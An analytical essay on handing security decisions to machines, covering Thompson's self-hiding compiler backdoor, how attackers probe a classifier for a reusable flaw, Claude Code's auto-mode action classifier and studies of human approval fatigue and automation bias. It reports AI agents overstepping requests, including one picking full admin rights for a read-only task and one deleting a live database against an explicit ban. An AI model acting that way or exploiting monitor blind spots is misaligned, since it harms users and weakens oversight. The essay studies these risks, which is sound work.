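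Nobody in these stories had to show that the rules led to better decisions. Surfing Complexity's *Book Review Trust in Numbers* (2024) summarises the book as claiming that rigorous methods spread because outsiders distrusted certain professions, not because the methods gave better results. The same pressure acts on a security manager after a theft. She can tell an inquiry that a program applied the same written rules to every request, or that her records officer thought the man seemed honest. The first answer is safer for her, even if the officer makes fewer mistakes than the program. This would also help explain why the NSA's director promised machines only weeks after Snowden's leaks, when Congress and the press were criticising his agency.

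The preference for rules is sometimes justified. An officer who has known one engineer for years may approve his request without a thought but question a newcomer at length. Under a written rule, both must meet the same conditions, and an engineer who is refused can ask which one he failed to meet. A firm can also use both rules and discretion. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter says that professional discretion can temper rules.

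The defence may work less well for AI than for a checklist. A large machine-learning model usually has no written rule that a manager could read out to an inquiry, so its decision looks impersonal but isn't easy to explain. Some evidence also suggests that using a machine doesn't take the blame away from its owners. *How Humans Judge Machines* describes experiments in which researchers randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge the actions of either a machine or a human. Delegating work to AI tended to move responsibility up the chain of command. A manager who replaces her records officer with a machine to protect herself might therefore get more of the blame for the next theft, because no officer stands between her and the decision. These were volunteers' opinions, though, and a court or regulator may judge differently.

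### Control over skilled workers

David Noble, another historian, thought that employers often automate to take power away from skilled workers. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) describes how American companies automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. The case is useful because companies had two ways to automate, and one left far more of the work to the machinist.

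General Electric had developed that method, called record-playback, by 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The tape could then run the machine to make identical parts. In the other method, numerical control, a programmer in an office converted the engineering drawing into coded instructions on a tape, which the machine followed. The machinist no longer decided how to cut the part, although operators often read the tape to spot programming errors in advance. General Electric demonstrated record-playback to machine builders and aircraft companies, found little interest, and dropped it in favour of numerical control.

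Decades later, Earl Troup, one of the engineers, told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of the speed, the number of cuts and the output, and that numerical control moved this control to management. Managers had reason to want it because machinists often held back their output, partly for fear that the company would cut their rates if they worked faster. In 1946, machinists had also led the biggest strike in General Electric's history.

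Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, ties this to a wider distrust of people among engineers, who came to regard human judgement as "human error". Noble also describes asking two managers at a Connecticut factory why machinists couldn't write their own programs, which were often simple. The managers gave technical reasons, and he pointed out that the machinists already did much of what they described. One manager finally confided that they didn't want the machinists to write programs. According to a former machine tool designer, numerical control also appealed for security reasons in the anti-communist 1950s, because it looked like a way to get blueprints off the shop floor, where spies might find them.

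Some good objections to this account come from Noble's own research. Record-playback copied any error in the pattern it recorded from, and its motors added more errors during recording and playback. Many visitors thought the equipment, which contained some 200 electronic tubes, was too complex for a workshop. It also couldn't produce the most complicated shapes the US Air Force wanted. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid to install more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. A company could accept a free machine without wanting to weaken its machinists. Noble acknowledges these practical causes, and explains that he stresses control because other historians tend to leave it out. His evidence shows that the motive existed, but can't show how much it mattered.

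B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the business, objected that numerical control had not taken power from machinists in the workshops he knew. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that small workshops, most with fewer than 50 employees, owned about 90 percent of the machines and used them because they suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the equipment, so Kuttner's ownership figure was probably wrong. Kuttner's experience still suggests that the same machine can weaken machinists in an aircraft factory and help them in a small workshop, depending on who writes the programs.

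The machines also raised productivity. In *Automation after the Assembly Line*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith studied American industries from 1970 to 2010, when computerised machine tools were spreading. Industries with more exposure to the technology increased their output per worker and employed fewer production workers. This weakens any claim that managers wanted only control. But the data begin more than 20 years after General Electric shelved record-playback, so they don't show whether the rejected method would have done as well. Boustan and colleagues also found that union members escaped the job losses, which fits Noble's view that a machine's effects depend partly on workers' power.

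In security, the skilled worker is someone like the system administrator, who understands the network better than his managers do. He can refuse an order, delay it, or tell a journalist about it. A program does none of these things and will carry out unlawful instructions just as it does lawful ones. A security chief who preferred a program for this reason would be unlikely to say so in public, so the lack of such statements proves little either way. Managers' decisions after a fair trial would be better evidence. If the trial showed that the records officer made fewer serious mistakes than the program, a manager who still replaced her would have some motive other than accuracy.

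### The expected loss from a decision

Such a trial has to weigh two kinds of error against each other, and against the cost of checking. The usual way to do so is to calculate the expected loss per decision:

L = b·m·C(miss) + (1 − b)·f·C(false alarm) + cost of review

Here b is the base rate of hostile requests, m is the miss rate among them, and f is the false-alarm rate among harmless requests. Each C is the cost of a single miss or a single false alarm.

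The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company receives a million requests, 100 of them hostile, so b is 0.0001. Its reviewers miss 20 percent of the hostile requests and wrongly stop 1 percent of the harmless ones. A machine misses 5 percent and wrongly stops 0.5 percent. A miss costs $100,000, and a false alarm costs $50 in lost time. A human review costs $2 and a machine review costs one cent.

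| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests let through | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests stopped | about 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| Loss from misses, per request | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Loss from false alarms, per request | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Cost of review, per request | $2.00 | $0.01 |
| Expected loss, per request | $4.50 | $0.76 |

The company would lose about $4.5 million with its reviewers and $760,000 with the machine. Since the machine does better on every line, the company would lose less with it whatever costs one assigned to the errors. Even so, about 98 percent of the requests the machine stops are harmless, because hostile requests are so rare.

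The choice is harder if the machine misses fewer hostile requests than the reviewers but raises more false alarms. Suppose it still misses 5 percent of hostile requests but wrongly stops 2 percent of harmless ones, twice as many as the reviewers do. It then catches 15 more hostile requests than they would and raises about 10,000 more false alarms. Leaving aside the cost of review, this is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 667 times as much harm as a false alarm. A firm that guards missile designs may well accept that trade-off, but it would make no sense for a firm that guards drawings of seat brackets.

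On these figures, the test that Degges proposed can score a useless program above a good one. A program that allowed every request would agree with the reviewers about 99.0 percent of the time, because they allow nearly everything too. The good machine in the table would agree with them only about 98.5 percent of the time, if its mistakes were independent of theirs. Agreement with people can't show that a machine is better than they are, and when attacks are rare it barely shows whether the machine stops them at all. A company would learn more by sending in requests it knows to be hostile and counting how many get through.

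### One flaw and a hundred requests

The machine's miss rate of 5 percent is an average that can describe two different situations. In one, each of the 100 hostile requests has its own 5 percent chance of success, so about five will probably succeed. In the other, there is a 5 percent chance that attackers know of a flaw that lets all 100 through, and otherwise the machine stops every one. The expected number of misses is five in both cases. But a company that could survive five thefts might not survive 100, and the formula doesn't account for this if it gives every miss the same cost.

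Attackers also learn. Suppose one attacker sends all 100 requests, varying them until one succeeds, and each new variation has a 5 percent chance. On average he needs about 20 attempts. If he then repeats the request that worked, and nobody notices, about 81 of his 100 requests will get past the machine, compared with 20 for reviewers who judged each request afresh. The machine made fewer errors in the trial only because the requests didn't come from someone who was learning from the results.

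People can share a flaw too. If every reviewer had the same training and believed the same forged letter, an attacker could find a letter that worked in about five attempts and then reuse it, so about 96 of his requests would succeed. But reviewers usually differ, and one may mention that she has seen the same odd letter three times this week. A program is consistent because its copies are identical.

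In the nineteenth century, the British Parliament wanted a way to tell whether an insurance company was sound, after several had collected premiums and then failed. According to Surfing Complexity, experienced actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no mechanical procedure could replace judgement, and that uniform rules of calculation might produce "uniform errors". The actuaries had an obvious interest in keeping their discretion, but they were right that a rule which passes one unsound company will pass every other company with the same weakness.

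Even without an attacker, an error shared by many machines can cause more failures in a single morning than any careless records officer could. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers against intruders. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Shared systems have a corresponding advantage, because a repair can reach every copy within hours, while retraining a large staff takes months. This advantage depends on how soon somebody notices the flaw. Suppose, in the example, that attackers have some chance of finding a flaw and using it for all 100 requests before anyone repairs it, and that the machine otherwise misses its usual five. The machine still lets fewer requests through on average than the reviewers do if that chance is below about 16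 percent, but few organisations could say whether theirs is.

### The people behind the program

A programmer could plant a flaw deliberately and hide it where almost nobody would find it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains in stages how to do this. It was Ken Thompson's lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Thompson was one of the creators of Unix, an operating system that was widely used by then.

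Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that the computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and mistranslated it. The login program then accepted both the user's own password and one that Thompson knew, so he could log in as anyone. The login program's source code showed no sign of this, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have become suspicious.

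Thompson then removed that evidence. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers use the old version to translate the new one. He added a second alteration, which detected the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the translation. He could then delete both from the source code. Anyone who translated the clean source code with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler, which would still produce login programs that accepted his password.

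Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Inspecting the source code doesn't help, and the same trick could be hidden at a lower level, even in the code built into the hardware. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is safe.

There is a defence against the version he described. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler showed how to test a suspect compiler using a second one written by different programmers. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then translates the same source code again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, the final output should match it bit for bit. Any difference needs an explanation. The test works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick, so whoever runs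 it still has to trust that the two groups of programmers haven't conspired or fallen victim to the same intruder.

The aircraft-parts firm that replaces its records officer with a program therefore still relies on the programmers who wrote the program, the people who wrote the compiler, and the administrators who can change the rules. These people may be more skilled than the officer, and a large supplier has a reputation to protect and other customers who may notice if something is wrong. But the firm has never met most of them and can't dismiss them. A dishonest programmer at the supplier could also do more damage than a dishonest records officer, by opening the files of every firm that bought the program rather than giving away one firm's drawings.

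## How people are removed from security decisions step by step

Organisations usually hand a decision to a machine in stages, rather than all at once as the NSA's director proposed to do in 2013. A person first makes the decision, then approves what the machine proposes, then handles only the cases the machine can't settle, and finally reads reports of what it has done. Managers can usually give a good reason for each step, but each one leaves the organisation with less information about how well the machine and the person perform. The organisation therefore tends to have the weakest evidence when it takes the last step.

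### From deciding to reading reports

The firm that makes aircraft parts could go through all four stages in handling requests for its restricted drawings. At first the records officer decides every request herself. She is slow and not always consistent, but she judges each request without being told what answer to expect. The firm could run a program on the same requests without showing her its answers, then study the cases where the two disagree.

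In the second stage, the program recommends an answer and she approves or rejects it. The argument for this is that the program applies the rules more consistently and she can still catch its mistakes. The firm can now easily count her approvals and rejections, but they are hard to interpret because she sees the program's answer before forming her own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) argues that a reviewer's errors then stop being independent of the machine's. If the program has accepted a forged contract, she is more likely to accept it too.

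In the third stage, the program allows routine requests by itself and sends her only the doubtful ones. Managers can point out that she approved nearly everything anyway, and that she will look harder at twenty requests a day than at four hundred. But the firm loses her judgement on everything the program classifies as routine. If that includes a theft, she never sees it, so her decisions can show which of the program's alarms were false but not which thefts it missed.

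In the last stage, the program settles the doubtful requests as well, and she reads a weekly summary. Organisations usually justify this by speed and volume, as the security chiefs at the RSAC conference did. The firm can still learn of mistakes from the program's log, from complaints by engineers whose requests it refused, and from thefts that come to light in some other way. By the time she finds a mistake, the drawing has gone, and she can prevent the next one only if she can stop the program. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, gives early results from its own poll in *rsa 2026 the agent revolution is already here*. In that poll, 56 percent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

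Francis deSouza of Google Cloud described much the same sequence in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He said the industry had moved from defence led by people to defence with a human in the loop, and then to defence led by AI and overseen by people. Ghanem attributes the drift to two causes, neither of which requires anyone to think the officer is bad at her job. People stop checking a machine that is usually right, and once the machine works in seconds, their approval becomes a bottleneck that somebody will want to remove.

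### Claude Code's permission prompts

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic moved many users of Claude Code from the second stage to the third, and it published figures to justify the change. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and changes software by running commands on a developer's computer. A bad command could delete a database or send private code to a stranger.

Until then, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts and warned of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when asked to approve many similar requests. Users who were tired of the prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage, but had to configure the sandbox for every new capability. They could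 also turn off all the prompts, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations.

Many users switched the prompts off, or came close to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that by June almost half of the active users who ran the program from a command line had written a standing rule that let certain commands through without a prompt. Five percent had allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows whatever that program does. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Many users had therefore removed themselves from the decision before the company did.

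Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

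From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another mode. Large corporate customers had to opt in at first. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Claude Code's documentation, lists auto mode as the starting mode for recent versions of the program in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Users can still choose to approve each action, but those who never open the settings now see only the exceptions.

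### The same commands before testers and classifier

The company's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

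The testers stopped only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so they would have caught just those six if they had reviewed what the classifier let through and behaved as they did in the experiment. The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

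These figures call for caution because Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product, and it sells subscriptions that are worth more if the agent can work for hours without stopping to ask. The testers worked in an artificial environment on projects that weren't theirs, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. The comparison also covers only misses, not false alarms. At Gusto, one of the customers Anthropic cites, about 10 percent of sessions included a block, but Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how many blocks were justified.

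Even so, the gap is probably too wide for the artificial setting to explain. If developers were four times as attentive to their own projects as the testers were, they would stop about 54 percent of the dangerous commands, still far fewer than the classifier stopped.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This evidence is less artificial, but the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and developers with riskier projects may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

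The classifier misses some dangerous actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic presumably expects people to review these changes more carefully than the testers reviewed permission prompts.

### What people are asked to review

Claude Code users are also asked to approve plans, which list the steps the agent will take. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Perhaps people review well when a question deserves some thought, and the permission prompts failed because users had to answer hundreds that did not.

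Many permission prompts are also hard to answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line, the least informative format it considers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. The study examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that missing or poorly informed user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information for a proper decision (a few reports involved both).

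However, the 39 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A user may reject a plan because he wants a different design, not because he sees a danger, and a long plan gives him more to object to than a single command. The figure suggests that users read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a better test of this reading. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who judged all 18 actions blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.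 They also distinguished between actions. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

But the participants worked in much easier conditions than a developer does. They saw only eighteen prompts, too few to tire anyone much, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. A real reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests in a row. The participants still let through about 40 percent of the excessive actions.

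The study also casts doubt on the usual argument for the third stage, that people review actions more carefully when they have fewer to review. In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participants, including all seven excessive ones. The participants blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, no more than the people who had judged everything. A third group wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still saw about 11 prompts each. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who saw all 18 prompts.

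Yan worked alone, had only 34 to 44 people in each group, and did not randomly assign some of those who wrote rules. The study also can't show whether 400 prompts are worse than 20, though Anthropic's figures suggest they are. But a firm that cuts its officer's workload so that she will pay more attention should check whether she does.

Many users have no good option. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer over which they have little or no control. A user who picks the AI reviewer may just be avoiding the prompts. Companies could ask fewer and better questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that letting its agent act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent. Other products ask users to approve a whole plan instead of every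 step.

### Why an approval rate proves little

By August, the share of prompts that Claude Code's users approved had reached 97 percent. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex, though it acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether users were careless. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of the requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves everything without reading it.

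| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only the dangerous requests | 99.9% | 10 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Stops the dangerous requests and 290 harmless ones | 97% | 10 |
| Rejects 3 percent at random | 97% | 0.3 on average |

Two of these reviewers approve 97 percent of requests, but one stops every dangerous request and the other stops almost none. The rise in the approval rate from 93 percent in March to 97 percent in August is also ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer unreasonable requests, or the users who objected most often may have moved to another mode.

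The approval rate doesn't measure trust either. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust, so a company that treats each approval as a sign of trust in its agent may be misreading it.

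An organisation can find out whether its reviewers check requests carefully or approve them out of habit by planting requests it knows are dangerous, as Anthropic's vendor did. Some airports test their security staff the same way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Ghanem recommends that organisations plant such cases regularly, track how many their reviewers catch, and compare how often a reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. If the records officer has approved 1,000 recommendations in a row from a program that errs once in 100 cases, she has probably approved about ten mistakes.

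Approving a planted case must do no damage, which is why the vendor changed only the text on the testers' screens. Planted cases must also look like real requests, or the officer will learn to spot only the tests. They may improve her work, because a person who expects to find something tends to keep looking.

### When the machine and the reviewer nearly always agree

Randall Degges proposed a test in which a company removes the human reviewer once she and the machine nearly always agree. Approval fatigue adds another flaw to this test. If the reviewer sees the machine's answer and has stopped reading the requests, she agrees with everything, and the company removes her based on reviews she never did.

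Even with an alert reviewer who never makes a mistake, a clean record supports less than one might expect. Suppose the machine errs in a share p of its decisions, and that each decision is independent of the others. The chance that it makes no error in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a clean run is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call it the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. After 3,000 decisions without an error, the limit is one error in 1,000. If the machine handles a million requests a year, the record is still compatible with 1,000 errors a year. The company would need 300,000 decisions without an error to bring the limit down to one in 100,000.

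The company is mainly concerned about dangerous requests, and it has far less evidence about those. If 10 in 10,000 requests are dangerous, 3,000 requests contain about three. A machine that misses 63 percent of dangerous requests still has a 5 percent chance of stopping all three, so 3,000 clean decisions can't rule out a machine that misses most dangerous requests. To show with 95 percent confidence that the machine misses no more than about 5 percent, the company would have to see it stop about 60 dangerous requests without a miss. It could wait for about 60,000 requests to come in, which would include about that many dangerous ones, or it could plant 60 itself.

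The calculation also assumes that the machine and the requests stay the same. A software update can introduce new errors, and an attacker who finds a weakness will return to it. The company should start counting again after every significant change, but by then it may have no reviewer to compare the machine with.

If a second AI system replaces the reviewer, the company also needs to know whether the two systems make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions in a million, and a classifier misses 5 percent of the dangerous actions researchers plant. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, about 50 of the agent's dangerous actions get through. But if both systems learned from similar data, the classifier may miss 15 percent of the dangerous actions the agent comes up with itself, so 150 get through. Ghanem calls the ratio of the second number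 to the first, here 3, the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

Anthropic's experiment used planted commands, so this ratio can't be calculated from it for Claude and its classifier. Ghanem expects people's errors to differ more from a machine's than another machine's do, but reports no experiment and treats the claim about AI systems that share their origins as a hypothesis. Even if Ghanem is right, the six commands that only the testers caught suggest that people are of little use as a check when they aren't paying attention.

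### Keeping people for what nobody can undo

Several security specialists accept that people can't review everything and want to save human attention for the decisions that matter most. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security and among the most outspoken of them, told Lyons (2026) in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* that people "are not terribly consistent". The Next Web reports that he compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false alarms. He expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and quite soon a poor one. According to The Executive Brief's *Amazon Security’s Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail*, he would use human approval only where it is absolutely needed.

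For the rest, Brandwine relies on limits and named owners. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of access, and further rules narrow that access to the task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on Eric's behalf, not that Eric acted himself. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) explains why companies have to assign this responsibility deliberately. Colleagues who sign off on a change can be questioned and punished, but when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has decided who is.

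Amazon still uses human approval in places. AWS, its cloud computing division, recommends on its security blog that a person approve code written by agents before it goes into production. The company has also moved back a stage. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI after internal documents noted a "trend of incidents". Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

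Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) presents a table for deciding where people should approve an AI system's actions. It has a row for each security task in which the system's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how freely the system may act, who answers for it, where a person approves or reverses its actions, what harm remains possible, and when the permission expires. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes fraudulent emails from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but a wrong deletion may destroy a genuine message for good, so the security chief sets the permissions for reading and deleting separately. An expiry date is a useful precaution against drift, because the system's authority lapses unless somebody renews it.

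Ghanem also treats reversibility as the most important criterion, since an error that someone can undo is only a setback. The article adds four others: how serious the harm would be, how quickly someone has to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the information the machine relies on. By these standards, a machine may block a suspicious internet address by itself if the block expires automatically. A person should approve changes to the code that checks passwords, preferably after forming an opinion without seeing the machine's. People should always decide on changes to the machine's own limits.

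A 2025 incident illustrates why being able to undo an AI agent's actions matters more than giving it instructions. During a public trial of a coding platform, an agent deleted a live database although the user had explicitly forbidden changes. Ghanem notes that the data was recovered from a backup.

Sorting actions in this way is itself a security decision, and it can go wrong. Copying one drawing to a USB stick looks trivial but can't be undone. An attacker may also split a serious theft into steps that each look small and reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that practitioners saw agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions, so a list of forbidden actions won't catch every unrequested action. The officer may give more thought to one important request a week than to each of four hundred a morning, but Yan's results are a reason to test that with planted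 requests.

### Reviewers in name only

Under European law, a person's signature on a decision doesn't always prove that a person made it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people for banks on how likely they are to repay a loan.

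A bank employee formally decided whether to grant the loan, so SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied information. Barot (2024) explains in *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority's research laboratory, that bank employees systematically followed the score and never contested it. The court therefore treated calculating the score as the automated decision. Its test was whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding on a contract.

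The court's test is who really decides, regardless of whether the employees were right to follow the score. If the score was nearly always correct, even a careful employee would have agreed with it nearly every time, just as a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests when one in a thousand is dangerous. A European firm that dismissed everyone its insider-threat software flagged, with a manager signing each letter, could face the same argument. But blocking a single file copy would seldom affect the employee seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

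Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Barot concludes that oversight is a formality unless it offers a real alternative to the system's answer.

This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for uses the Act lists by name, such as credit scoring and software that monitors employees' behaviour, and the second is for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A coding assistant like Claude Code isn't on the list.

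Article 14 doesn't specify what share of the machine's errors the overseer has to catch. A firm could give its records officer a stop button and a course on automation bias, then have her review four hundred requests a morning. A regulator would have trouble showing from the officer's approval rate that her oversight was ineffective.

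## How the people who remain judge the machine's advice

If the firm that makes aircraft parts keeps its records officer as a check on the program, her value depends on how often she catches the thefts it misses. Their joint miss rate is the program's miss rate multiplied by the chance that she misses the same request. Suppose the program misses 5 percent of hostile requests and she misses 20 percent when she works alone. If their errors are independent, together they miss 5% × 20% = 1%. But if she usually follows the program and misses 90 percent of the thefts it lets through, together they miss 5% × 90% = 4.5%, so her review stops only one more theft in every 200 attempts.

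People can also make the same errors as a machine without deferring to it. Anthropic's testers never saw its classifier's answers, yet they stopped only about 5 percent of the planted commands that the classifier missed, compared with nearly 14 percent of all planted commands. The commands the classifier missed may have been harder for people too.

The joint miss rate also assumes that the officer can only add refusals. If she can release what the program has blocked, trusting a good program too little can let through more thefts than trusting it too much. Suppose she works independently, so that the joint rate is 1 percent, but wrongly releases 10 percent of the thefts the program blocks. That adds 95% × 10% = 9.5%, and the total of 10.5 percent is more than twice the 5 percent the program would miss alone. In this example, she reduces the number of thefts only if she wrongly releases fewer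 than about 4 percent of those the program blocks.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the experiment in detail.

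Eighty students each completed eight short flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right.

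| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second line of the table shows errors of omission, in which people fail to act because they got no alert. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The third line shows errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction. Students with the aid followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. The group without the aid got no instructions, so it couldn't make this kind of error.

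In the 1999 article, people with the aid did better over all 100 events. The abstract says that people without it did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on health care, similarly found that most research showed computerised advice improved performance overall, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

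Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm the errors do. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If a mistake on those events does more than about twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students were better off without the aid. The failures in the experiment were no more serious than the other events, but in security they may be much more serious, because a thief looks for requests that the program will let through.

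On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. They still relied on it heavily, and those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. An officer who tells her firm that she is sceptical of the program might therefore still seldom check it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated these results as a warning about modern cockpits. That goes a little far, since the participants were students with ten minutes of practice, and missing a gauge put no lives at risk.

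### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

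How much people relied on the algorithm depended on their background in AI, meaning what they knew about it, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. Those with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain the pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

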